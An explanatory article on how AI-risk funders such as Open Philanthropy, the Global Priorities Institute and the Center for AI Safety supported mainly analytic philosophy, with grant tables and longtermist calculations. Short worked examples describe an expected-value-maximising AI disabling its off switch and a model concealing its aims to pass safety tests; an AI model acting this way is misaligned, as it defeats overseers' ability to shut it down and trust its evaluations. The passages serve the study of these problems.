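# Analytic, critical and continental philosophy in the funding of AI risk research

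## The philosophical traditions and the question about their funding

Philanthropists who worry that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe have paid for a good deal of philosophy. Most of it is analytic philosophy, the dominant style in English-speaking universities, which relies on explicit argument, definition and often formal models. Little of the money has gone to continental philosophy, a loose family of traditions from modern France and Germany, to philosophers who study how technology changes its users, or to feminist philosophers who write about dependence and care. Some critics see this as bias, while others think analytic methods suit the questions being studied. Part of the difficulty is that philosophers don't agree on what the labels "analytic" and "continental" mean or whether to keep using them.

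### Analytic and continental philosophy

Outsiders first applied the labels "analytic" and "continental". John Stuart Mill wrote of a "continental" style in 1838 to contrast the poet and thinker Coleridge with the English utilitarian Bentham. R. G. Collingwood, an Oxford idealist, used "analytic philosophy" in 1933 for a group of people he disapproved of. The philosopher Tim Crane retells this history in The Ideas Letter's *Bloodless Pedantry* and concludes that no doctrine or method unites either camp. J. L. Austin studied the nuances of ordinary speech, Bertrand Russell looked for logical form, and W. V. O. Quine thought philosophy of science was philosophy enough, yet all three count as analytic. Continental philosophy is an even looser grouping that includes phenomenology (the close description of experience as people live it), hermeneutics (the theory of interpretation), existentialism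 and much else. Few of the philosophers usually included in it would have accepted the name.

On Crane's account, analytic and continental philosophers differ only in which canonical texts they read and how they read them. Some authors, such as Kant, Hegel and Wittgenstein, belong to both canons, but the two camps stress and ignore different things in their work. The distinction therefore reflects training and reading habits, which is much less than most people mean by it.

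Many philosophers would understandably like to drop the terms. In the comments on *The Paradox of Analytic Philosophy's Success*, a post about Crane's essay on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, one person called them leftovers from "our teachers' teachers". Another replied that the differences may well be shallow but that they exist and matter in practice. The numbers mostly support the second commenter.

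Pablo Contreras Kallens, Daniel Hicks and Carolyn Dicey Jennings used a clustering algorithm to group 127 philosophy PhD programmes by their graduates' specialisms and the keywords graduates chose to describe them. According to Daily Nous' *A New Topography of Philosophy* (2022), a two-way split put 87 programmes in a group marked by "analytic", "mind" and "logic/formal", and 40 in a group marked by "continental", "phenomenology" and "critical theory". A three-way split fitted better, separating 15 programmes strong in philosophy of science from the analytic group and leaving the other 40 where they were. Only 15 of those 40 are continental in the core sense, while 17 lean towards history, medieval thought and religion, and eight towards applied ethics, gender and feminism. Graduates could choose "analytic" and "continental" as keywords, so the clusters partly record how graduates label their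 programmes.

The divide looks starker in the journals, where the evidence doesn't depend on how philosophers describe themselves. In *The Continental/Analytic Divide Is Alive and Well in Philosophy* (2022), Eric Schwitzgebel counted articles that mention particular philosophers in four prestigious journals: *Philosophical Review*, *Mind*, the *Journal of Philosophy* and *Noûs*. Until the 1940s or 1950s, the leading journals mentioned Nietzsche about as often as other philosophy journals did, in roughly 5% of articles. Since 2000, only 48 of 1,760 articles in the four journals (2.7%) have mentioned any of Nietzsche, Heidegger, Sartre, Foucault or Derrida. About a fifth mention Frege, the German logician whom analytic philosophers treat as a founder. Some of the continental figures were influential in ethics, but Schwitzgebel found only 38 articles mentioning them over 17 years in two leading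 ethics journals. The measure is crude because a passing mention counts as much as a long discussion, so if anything it overstates the journals' engagement with continental philosophy.

Michael Dummett, a leading analytic philosopher, wrote in 1993 that it was as if analytic and continental philosophers were working in different subjects, a remark Franca d'Agostini quotes in *Is There Still (if There Has Been At All) an Analytic–Continental Divide?* The opposition was established in the United States by the late 1960s, according to *The Analytic Turn in American Philosophy*, a history by Sander Verhaegh. Continental thought is not marginal outside philosophy departments, however. Crane points out that Foucault is the most-cited academic on Google Scholar, and that analytic philosophy has had little impact on the rest of the academy.

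### Six fields and what they ask about AI

Decision theory is the formal study of rational choice under uncertainty. Its central quantity is expected value, the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. This is written EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o), where a is an action and o runs over its possible outcomes. A typical question about AI is whether a machine that maximises expected value would let people switch it off. Suppose it expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if it keeps running and none if it stops, and that disabling the switch uses up one unit. Then disabling the switch scores 99 and allowing shutdown scores 0, whatever the units measure. Theorists ask which preferences would avoid this result without making the machine useless.

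Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people, or different people, exist. It bears on whether human extinction caused by AI would be bad only for the people who died, or whether the absence of all later generations would be a further loss. The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so the loss of those generations could outweigh everything else. On person-affecting views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist have little or no claim. The total view also prefers a trillion barely tolerable lives, worth one unit of wellbeing each, to ten billion lives worth 50 units each, because the trillion lives have the larger sum. Derek Parfit, who did most to found the field, named this notorious problem the repugnant conclusion.

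Formal epistemology is the use of probability and logic to say what it is rational to believe. Here a natural question is how much comfort to take when an AI model passes a safety test. Say that before the test you give a 10% chance that the model conceals its real aims. An honest model passes 95% of the time, and a concealing model, which has every reason to behave well under observation, passes 90% of the time. Bayes' theorem then puts the chance of concealment after a pass at 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.855), or about 9.5%. The test has told you almost nothing. (The figures are invented; the point about tests that both kinds of model pass is general.)

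Critical theorists examine whose power a practice or a body of knowledge serves. Max Horkheimer, Theodor Adorno and others in the Frankfurt School began this tradition in Germany between the wars. A critical theorist might ask who gains when the companies that build AI also define its dangers. The characteristic method is ideology critique, which explains ideas by the social interests behind them and treats the sincerity of the people who hold them as a side issue. Christoph Schuringa's *A Social History of Analytic Philosophy* (2025), the book that Crane was reviewing, applies this method to analytic philosophy, which it traces to the liberalism and empiricism of a rising bourgeoisie. Crane objects that exposing the origins of an idea doesn't refute it. Someone who kept quiet about politics under McCarthyism, for instance, might also have had good reasons to think that parts of philosophy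 are politically neutral. The same objection applies to anyone who explains a philosophical fashion by the money behind it.

Philosophy of technology studies how tools and technical systems shape action, perception and politics. Its practitioners tend to start from a device in use. They might ask, for example, how seeing a risk score before the file affects a judge's own assessment of a defendant. The judge can overrule the score, but she now has to justify departing from it, and that alone may change what she looks for. Many writers in the field draw on phenomenology, especially Heidegger's, while others work closer to engineering or analytic ethics.

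Feminist ethics starts from dependence, relationships and unequal power, whereas much of older moral philosophy started from independent adults making agreements. Care ethics, its best-known branch, treats looking after particular people as central to morality. A care ethicist might ask what an AI company owes a lonely person who has come to rely on its chatbot for companionship, and what happens when the company withdraws the product.

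These six fields do not divide neatly into two camps. Much feminist ethics is analytic in style, with definitions, counterexamples and numbered premises. Sally Haslanger, for example, uses an "ameliorative" method, in which she asks what purposes a concept such as gender ought to serve and then redesigns the concept to serve them. This is a feminist project that uses the standard tools of analytic philosophy. Alice Crary is even harder to place. Her New School faculty profile lists work on Wittgenstein and Austin, two major figures in the analytic canon, alongside critical theory, feminism and animal ethics, and one of her articles is titled "Wittgenstein Does Critical Theory". She has also published "Against Effective Altruism" (2021) and co-edited a book of essays on the same theme. Crary knows the analytic tradition from the inside, so her objections can't be attributed to unfamiliarity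 with it.

### AI safety and AI ethics

A second divide, within AI research itself, is between the AI safety community, which grew up around loss of control and catastrophe, and the AI ethics community, which grew up around present harms and injustice. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. They summarize the contrast as one between control and justice, with safety researchers asking how to make a system pursue the right objective and ethics researchers asking whose objective it is.

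They also tried to measure the gap. From some 102,000 papers presented at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they kept 6,442 on safety or ethics, sorted these by keyword, and mapped who wrote with whom. By their count, 83.1% of collaborations joined authors of the same category, and 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two communities. The 83.1% figure needs some care, because about half of the authors in the network (2,328 of 4,564, all with at least two papers) had used terms from both keyword lists and so belong to neither pure camp. Separate circles of co-authors clearly exist, but it is less certain how far apart their ideas are.

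The word "safety" accounts for some of the separation between the traditions. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini 2025) distinguishes three conceptions of the field. Under the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from building and using AI systems, whether from biased hiring software or from a machine that escapes human control. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field, wholly or mainly, to large-scale disasters from future systems. The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in bridges or aircraft and manages the risk.

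Researchers often say they hold the broad view but work with a narrower one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite the AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work. According to its welcome page, the site exists mainly because of the danger of powerful misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims and behaviour don't fit what people intend or value. They think the boundary matters because it affects which research gets priority and which experts are heard in policy debates. Using Haslanger's method, they argue for the Safety Conception on the grounds that it explains what the field's recognised projects have in common and that using it would probably reduce more harm.

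The term "AI safety" is not used uniformly, however. A survey of published research in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* found that only a very small fraction of AI safety papers dealt explicitly with extinction. The sample included established safety-engineering outlets, which would lower that fraction. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that "safety" has been expanding to cover milder harms, including harms to mental wellbeing, and that this has both benefits and drawbacks.

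The choice of conception determines which philosophical work counts as AI safety. The Engineering Conception excludes abstract arguments about what a rational machine would want, although these are among the best-known philosophical work on AI risk. The Catastrophic Conception makes these arguments central but excludes work on surveillance or bias. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that even the broad Safety Conception leaves out questions about power and legitimacy, which don't translate naturally into the language of harm reduction. A critical theorist's main question could therefore fall outside AI safety even if the field adopted the broad definition.

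### The claim about the money

Much of the money for work on catastrophic AI risk comes from donors close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good, judged impartially, with a given amount of money or time. Many effective altruists are drawn to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in present decisions. The largest philanthropic funder of AI risk work is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.

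Critics of this funding claim that funders favoured formal analytic work, that this choice shaped how people in AI safety think, and that something of value was lost as a result. Each claim could be true even if the next is false. For example, engineers might have ignored the philosophers whom the donors paid, or the philosophers might have shaped the field and improved it.

Each assertion also needs its own kind of evidence. Grant records can show that funding was lopsided, but "favoured" also implies that donors preferred one tradition. A donor who wants work on catastrophe may fund whichever philosophers offer it, and may reject a proposal on workplace surveillance because of its topic, without any view about its style. Evidence of influence on safety thinking would have to come from the technical work, in the problems researchers choose and how they define success. Loss is the hardest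 to establish, because it requires naming a danger or remedy that the funded work missed and the other traditions would have identified.

Observers explain the pattern in four ways. Defenders of formal philosophy say that its tools fit the questions, because anyone dividing a budget between pandemics and AI has to compare probabilities and stakes, and decision theory is the study of how to do that. Critical theorists answer that donors chose a philosophy that suited them, one in which their own wealth and power are never examined. Philosophers of technology and feminist ethicists are less concerned with the donors' motives than with what the formal framing misses. They argue that picturing AI risk as a contest with an agent that has the wrong goals leads people to overlook artefacts that change their users and relationships in which some people depend on others. Some observers doubt that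 the traditions ever competed for funds. In their view, the traditions have separate funders, so a critical theorist whose salary comes from a university or a different foundation has not lost anything to a decision theorist on an EA grant.

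## Grants, institutes and fellowships that brought philosophers into AI risk

Between 2018 and 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended about $17.6 million in grants to the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an Oxford research institute for philosophy, economics and psychology. In 2023 it also funded, with a smaller sum, a fellowship for philosophers at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Only the fellowship money came from its AI risk programme. The GPI grants are harder to classify as AI risk funding, because Open Philanthropy gave other reasons for them and GPI's philosophers published little about AI until the institute's last few years.

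### The Oxford grants

Oxford philosophers were writing about AI catastrophe well before the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. The Forethought Foundation, a smaller charity led by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, supported academics and students working on how to do the most good. GPI shared that subject but had a more conventional academic plan. It described its mission, in the history it published on closing, as research on unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, impartially understood. It also wanted other academics to take up those questions.

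Open Philanthropy recommended the grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, published matching records of some of them.

| Award date | Amount | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018, with a supplement in August 2019 | $3,112,969 | Three research fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars, over five years |
| April 2020 | $3,298,715 | General support, specifically more research fellows in philosophy or economics |
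| 2021 | $3,333,997 | General support over four years |
| August 2022 | $2,296,001 | General support |
| February 2023 | $2,506,291 | Operational costs |
| October 2023 | $3,078,461 | Operational costs, in two grants |
| **Total** | **$17,626,434** | |

These amounts come from Open Philanthropy's list of grants to GPI. They average about $2.5 million a year over the institute's seven years, which is a lot for a subject that needs no laboratories. But the grants also paid for economists, psychologists, administrators and office space, so the total is an upper limit on what went to philosophy. Open Philanthropy didn't break it down by discipline. The two 2023 awards, nearly a third of the total, went on operational costs.

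The posts probably mattered more than the office. The 2018 grant paid for three early-career fellows without tenure, according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* page, and the 2020 grant was for hiring more. With a few years of salary, young philosophers could write about the far future or tiny probabilities before they had to find a permanent job elsewhere. The stated uses don't tie the money to any particular conclusion or paper.

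Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding GPI changed. In 2018 it filed the grant under its interest in supporting effective altruism. By 2021 its stated purpose was to enlarge the community of people researching humanity's long-run future. In 2023 it classed the work under global catastrophic risks, a division that included AI alongside biosecurity and other programmes. It never filed a GPI grant under the AI programme. It labelled about $9.7 million "Other Areas" and $7.9 million "Global Catastrophic Risks". The $17.6 million total therefore covers more than AI safety, although a critic could reasonably reply that the labels don't matter much, since the same donors paid for all of it and many of the same people cared about AI.

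The records give less detail on how the funder chose the amounts. For the 2020 grant, the committee that reviewed the proposal set the figure by combining its members' judgments, according to Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute* entry. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, was the investigator for the 2018 and 2021 grants. He also co-wrote a paper on tiny probabilities and enormous values with GPI's Teruji Thomas, which appeared in *Noûs* in 2024 and is on GPI's publication list. His own involvement in the research probably made him a better judge of its quality, but also less detached.

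### What GPI's philosophers published

GPI's closing list has 101 philosophy publications under six headings. Seventeen of the publications have no GPI staff member among their authors.

| Heading, shortened | Publications | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermism, existential risk and population ethics | 40 | "Optimum Population Size" |
| Decision theory and ethics | 27 | "In Defence of Fanaticism" |
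| Risks from AI | 13 | "AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment" |
| Digital minds | 9 | "Taking AI Welfare Seriously" |
| Political philosophy | 6 | "Economic Inequality and the Long-Term Future" |
| Mind and value | 6 | "Consciousness Makes Things Matter" |

Two thirds of the philosophy was about future generations or choice under uncertainty. Six of the 27 titles in decision theory mention fanaticism or tiny probabilities. Fanaticism, in the technical sense used here, is the view that any certain good, however large, is worth less than a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one. Suppose one charity will certainly save 900 people, and another has a one-in-a-billion chance of securing a trillion future lives. The gamble has the higher expected value, since 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000 lives, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Anyone who spends money to slightly reduce the probability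 of extinction has to decide how much weight to give this kind of calculation. AI is one application among several, and a philosopher can work on the problem for years without mentioning it.

The 13 papers on AI risk were all published in 2023 or later, whereas the earliest items in population ethics and decision theory date from 2019. (Journals are slow, and some of the AI papers may have circulated earlier as drafts.) Three people wrote or co-wrote ten of them. Elliott Thornley worked on four about designing agents that don't resist being switched off, and Adam Bales on four about takeover, catastrophic risk and related arguments. David Thorstad contributed two sceptical papers, one disputing the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence and one on the limits of theorems about power-seeking. While on GPI's staff, he also criticised standard calculations in favour of longtermism.

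The count of 13 papers out of 101 may understate GPI's interest in AI, because it leaves out nine on digital minds, most of which are about whether AI systems could be conscious or what people might owe them. Including those raises the share to about 22%. The economists listed five more papers on the risks and opportunities of AI, and the psychologists listed eight on AI and digital minds, one of which also appears among the philosophy papers. Much of the population ethics is also indirectly relevant to AI risk. Even counting the digital minds papers, most of what GPI's philosophers published was not about AI.

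None of the 101 titles includes the terms phenomenology, critical theory or feminist ethics. "Care" appears once, in the title of a paper about prudential concern, the concern people have for their own future. Titles are only a rough guide to how somebody argues, and the political philosophy includes work on inequality and on social experiments in an unjust world. The list also includes a chapter by an outside author on human extinction from a Thomist Christian perspective, so it isn't restricted to a single school. But the work is overwhelmingly analytic, as one would expect from an institute that described its subject as global priorities and hired people who already studied it.

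It is harder to say whether Open Philanthropy preferred the analytic style or just wanted work on these topics. Its grant pages list only the proposals it funded, so they don't show whether it ever turned down a phenomenologist or a critical theorist. The six grants to one institute are also only a sample of its giving, selected here because the institute employed philosophers.

### The Center for AI Safety's fellowship

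The Center for AI Safety recruited philosophers more deliberately. Its founder, Dan Hendrycks, trained in machine learning at Berkeley, and its other projects included technical research, courses and competitions. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered each fellow $60,000, a housing stipend and money for student fees for work from January to August 2023. It was aimed at PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, but the fellowship ended up supporting professors too. The fellowship was full-time, so fellows with theses on unrelated topics had to set them aside or work on them at weekends.

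In February 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,433,000 to the Center. According to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* entry, the grant supported the fellowship, a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well models withstand inputs designed to fool them) and prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference. The entry doesn't break down the total, which is sometimes mistaken for the cost of the fellowship alone. Ten stipends of $60,000 would come to $600,000 before housing, fees, speakers and staff. Open Philanthropy classified this grant under potential risks from advanced AI, unlike the GPI grants.

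The Center for AI Safety explained in its *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* description that it wanted philosophers because AI safety was a young field with vague concepts, which philosophers are good at handling. Fellows would find something unclear in the safety literature, examine it using conceptual analysis and the relevant philosophy, and publish the result to help researchers and decision-makers set their strategy. The sample questions included what processes might shape the behaviour of advanced systems and, although the Center had already committed itself to preventing catastrophe, whether such systems could pose an existential risk at all.

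The Center for AI Safety's preference for analytic philosophers shows in the method it asked for and the examples it gave. It wanted "rigorous conceptual analysis", a phrase that many analytic philosophers would use for their own work. On its *About Us* page, it named three philosophers who had helped to develop the field: Bostrom, the ethicist Peter Railton and the philosopher of mind David Chalmers, who all work in the analytic tradition. Vague concepts alone are a poor reason for this preference, because scholars of hermeneutics also work on unclear meanings, and a critical theorist would say that "safety" is exactly the kind of word that needs examining. The invitation was open to philosophers "from a variety of backgrounds", but a Heidegger scholar might still have guessed that the Center was looking for analytic philosophers.

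The thirteen guest speakers were a similar group. Four were technical researchers: Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah from DeepMind, and the academics Jacob Steinhardt and David Krueger. The other nine were philosophers or ethicists. They included Railton; Hilary Greaves, a former director of GPI; Lara Buchak, who works on risk and rational choice; Wendell Wallach, an ethicist associated with Yale's bioethics centre; and L. A. Paul and Shelly Kagan from Yale's philosophy department. None of the nine is chiefly known for critical theory, phenomenology or feminist ethics.

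Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, an assistant professor at Rutgers University–Newark, was one of the fellows. According to the Center for AI Safety's profile *Cameron Kirk-Giannini*, he worked on AI wellbeing, conflict and cooperation between future AI systems, and whether people could understand and safely use systems built as agents. Thornley held the fellowship in 2023 and began a postdoctoral post at GPI the same year, according to the University of Oxford's profile *Elliott Thornley*. His earlier publications were mainly in population ethics, and his move to the shutdown problem is about the clearest example of the fellowship's aim, which was to get people with formal training to work on AI questions.

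Between February and October 2023, the fellowship's news log recorded thirteen papers, four as journal publications and nine as drafts. The first was Thornley's "There are No Coherence Theorems". It disputes a common argument in AI safety, that mathematical results show any competent agent must act as if it were maximising expected utility or else make choices that leave it worse off for certain. J. Dmitri Gallow's "Instrumental Convergence?" questions another of the field's premises, that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as power and resources. Simon Goldstein wrote or co-wrote papers on AI systems that aim to shut themselves down, on combining goals so that a system accepts correction, and on how many powerful AI systems are likely to exist. William D'Alessandro asked whether an AI that followed moral rules would be safe, and Mitchell Barrington wrote about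 an AI with absolute constraints.

These are mostly decision theory and ethics applied to an imagined agent, as critics of the funding would predict. Several also challenge assumptions made by safety researchers, which fits the critics' account less well. The log also includes other kinds of work. Jacqueline Harding published on what it means to say that a language model represents something, and with three co-authors she argued that language models can't replace human research participants. She and Kirk-Giannini wrote a *Boston Globe* article about worrying over AI's present as well as its future, and later argued for the broad Safety Conception of the field.

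The authors posted some of the drafts on LessWrong, a web forum popular with AI safety researchers, and asked for comments. *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, the introduction to that collection, repeats the argument that philosophers specialise in imprecise and hard-to-define problems. Posting on the forum put the work in front of the people it was meant to help, many of whom would never read a philosophy journal, though comments alone do not show that they adopted it.

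In 2023 the Center for AI Safety reported that its fellowship had produced eighteen original papers, which were still awaiting publication, and that fellows had received $50,000 to run a workshop for technical and conceptual researchers. By 2026 it was claiming more than 25 papers, multiple workshops, a special issue of a top journal and a forthcoming book with Oxford University Press. The special issue, in *Philosophical Studies*, was edited by Kirk-Giannini, a fellow, and Hendrycks, the Center's founder. The numbers are plausible for a group of full-time researchers, but they are the Center's own and come from an advertisement for its next programme. A count of papers also doesn't measure whether anyone reads them or whether engineers use the work on interpretability.

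### Closures and a turn to economics and law

GPI closed at the end of July 2025 and gave no reason in its published history. The last award to GPI in Open Philanthropy's list dates from October 2023, and the four-year grant of 2021 would have run out in 2025. These dates are consistent with GPI closing because its funding ended, but equally with GPI deciding to close for other reasons and so not needing to ask for more. GPI said that a community of interested researchers would carry on parts of its work.

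The worldview investigations team at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which studied large background questions such as how likely AI systems are to seek power, wound down in the second half of 2025 as its members, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, left for other jobs. The organisation's leaders didn't order this, but they did close a separate team that was supposed to compare priorities within catastrophic risk, having concluded that it wasn't worth its staff's time. The two changes left the funder with few people researching catastrophic risks full-time, though the staff who choose grants still do some research as part of their work.

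Instead of repeating its philosophy fellowship, the Center for AI Safety invited economists, lawyers and scholars of international relations to its *AI and Society Fellowship* in 2026. The fellowship offered $25,000, travel and meals for twelve weeks in San Francisco, from 1 June to 21 August. That is about $9,000 a month, compared with $7,500 a month in 2023. The Center asked for preliminary results by the end of the summer and was particularly interested in projects that could show results within three to six months, which would be difficult for a philosopher writing a book.

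Some philosophers could apply, because the eligibility rules listed political philosophy as an adjacent discipline, alongside security studies. But the eight guest speakers in the Center's initial announcement were professors of economics, law, politics, international affairs and AI governance, and none had a title in philosophy. Christian Turner, an associate professor of law, won one of the places, and the University of Georgia School of Law's notice *Turner, Christian* gives his subject as AI governance.

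More surprisingly, the first questions in the Center's advertisement concern the distribution of power and wealth, public oversight of AI developers and their accountability, all of which critical theorists have long asked about. The Center, a safety organisation, had considerably widened its list of dangers, but it still turned to the disciplines that advise governments, expecting insights from people trained to think about markets, institutions and international politics. A critical theorist may well see that as confirming the complaint, though an economist would probably answer that economics is needed to study who will own the gains from AI.

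### Philosophers inside AI companies

Some of the philosophers whom AI risk funders had supported went on to work for AI companies. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) lists several of them. They include Amanda Askell, Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic, and Iason Gabriel, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Arianna Manzini, Julia Haas and Bales, who wrote those four GPI papers on AI risk, at Google DeepMind. In July 2026 the list added Harvey Lederman, who was joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character". It gives little detail about each person's work.

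Others moved to nonprofits. Robert Long, who had worked at the Center for AI Safety, now runs Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems could have wellbeing or moral claims. Patrick Butlin, a GPI author, works there too. Some of the same people appear in newer programmes. Project leads in a philosophy programme at the Future Impact Group, for example, included Thornley, then at GPI, Hendrycks from the Center for AI Safety, and Gabriel from Google DeepMind. One of the programme's projects involved training AI systems to help with decision theory and with acausal research, the study of how agents might coordinate without causal contact.

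These careers are better evidence that employers valued these people than that the grants led to their jobs, because someone who could get a fellowship at Oxford may well have got the company job anyway. Gabriel and Askell are better known for work on AI values and behaviour than for the puzzles about fanaticism that filled GPI's list.

Companies hired philosophers long before grants for AI risk were available to them. Cycorp, which spent decades trying to write down human common sense in formal logic, employed them as "ontological engineers". Tim O'Keefe, a specialist in ancient philosophy who worked there for a year after his PhD, recalled in a comment on the Daily Nous list that the company really cared about the ability to put statements and chains of reasoning into predicate logic. Some current work is more modest. Another commenter, Samuel Elgin, described giving an AI program a moral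 dilemma, challenging the weak points in its answer and reporting to the firm on how well it had reasoned.

The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* describes six-figure salaries and repeats a claim by OpenAI's Sam Altman that the company employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it designed rules for ChatGPT. No public list has close to that many names, so he may have been counting people the company consulted briefly. Critics quoted in the same coverage suspect "ethics-washing", or hiring philosophers mainly to look responsible. Hiring announcements can't settle whether the critics are right. Knowing whether a philosopher has ever stopped a product would help, but companies rarely publish this information.

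Industry has also employed a few people from the other traditions. Harald Wiltsche told Daily Nous that his doctoral student Ken Archer, who leads responsible AI work at Microsoft, was writing his dissertation on phenomenology and AI. Ashley Shew pointed to philosophers of technology who had moved into industry, including Johnny Soraker at Google and Pak-Hang Wong, who has since returned to a university. Readers volunteered these names in a comment thread, so they don't show how common such moves are, but they do contradict the strongest version of the complaint, that the industry has no use for anyone trained outside formal philosophy.

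## The case that formal philosophy fits the questions funders must answer

Most donors pick a cause first and then look for a good charity within it. Open Philanthropy thought that picking the cause might be the most important step, and tried to do it strategically. It had to compare malaria nets with better conditions for hens, and both with preventing an AI catastrophe that might never happen. Defenders of its spending on formal philosophy say that nobody can make such comparisons without taking a position in decision theory, population ethics or formal epistemology, so it made sense to pay people who had studied these fields. The funder held a similar view. Muehlhauser (2017) wrote *Technical and Philosophical Questions That Might Affect Our Grantmaking* for researchers, about questions that could change its overall strategy.

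### Two ways to spend $10 million

Suppose a funder has $10 million. It could pay for malaria prevention, vitamin A supplements or childhood vaccination. *Our Top Charities*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, puts the cost of saving a life through these programmes at between $3,500 and $5,500. At $5,000 per life, the money would save 2,000 people. Alternatively, the funder could pay for work that cuts the probability of human extinction by one in ten million. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, this work would save 10⁻⁷ × 8 × 10⁹ = 800 lives in expectation, fewer than the first option. But if the funder also counts 100 trillion people who might live in the future, it would save 10 million lives in expectation, 5,000 times as many as the first option.

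The 100 trillion is meant to be cautious. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, assumed a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, which gives 10¹⁷ people, and 0.1% of that is 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion. The one in ten million scales down an estimate from Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending on AI would cut existential risk (the risk of extinction or something comparably bad) by at least 0.001%, or one in 100,000. If returns are proportional, $10 million would cut it by at least one in ten million.

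The ranking therefore depends on three questions that more data on malaria would not settle. The first, from population ethics, is whether people who may never exist should count. The second, from decision theory, is whether a tiny probability should get its full weight, since the $10 million will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. The third, from epistemology, is what justifies putting the chance at one in ten million rather than one in ten billion.

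The two options are close if only present people count. The funder would switch to reducing extinction risk if it thought the chance of success was one in four million instead of one in ten million. (The figure of 800 is a little generous, because many of the eight billion would die of something else before a catastrophe late in the century, and because it counts an 80-year-old's death the same as an infant's.) Someone with no interest in the far future could therefore favour work on AI risk if they were slightly more optimistic about what the money could do.

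### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists often start with a rougher test, which scores a cause on its importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the size of the problem, tractability is how much of it extra effort would solve, and neglectedness is how little others are already doing. The test can be written as a product:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

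The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the good done by one more dollar. The last factor explains why small fields appeal to these donors: $1 million is a 10% increase for a field that has $10 million, but only 0.01% for a field with $10 billion. When Greaves and MacAskill were writing, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and it spent less than $30 million a year on it. Another $10 million would have raised that by more than a third. They called neglectedness crucial to their argument and weren't sure the argument would still hold if, say, 10% of the world's output already went to the best long-term projects. Anyone using the test today needs current spending figures.

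The three scores also involve more judgment than the formula suggests. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes how Max Dalton, who later directed the Centre for Effective Altruism, assessed research on neglected tropical diseases. Specialists had coined the label to distinguish those diseases from malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS, which attracted far more money. Dalton included all three because they were underfunded relative to the harm they did. His definition is reasonable for deciding where the next dollar should go, but by using it, a newcomer to the field overruled the specialists on what "neglected" meant.

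### Strong longtermism

Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. Greaves and MacAskill define its main version as the claim that, in the most important decisions people now face, every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They take the far future to begin a surprisingly long time from now, say after 100 years. This version is about which options are better, while a separate one is about what people ought to do.

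They argue for it by comparing near-term and far-future uses of $100. Their benchmark for the best anyone can do in the near term is bed nets, which saved a life for about $4,000 when they wrote, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then look for at least one way of spending $100 that does much more good in the far future. The obvious objection is that the effects of any action fade over time. They reply that some states of the world persist once they begin. Greaves and colleagues compare this to a golf ball on a putting green, which the wind keeps moving until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is one such state, and permanent rule by an AI system with bad goals might be another, so slightly changing the odds of either has lasting effects.

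Greaves and MacAskill compare three kinds of work, using three estimates of how many people will live in the future. The table gives the expected number of lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100.

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10¹⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preventing extreme pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
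| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bed nets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

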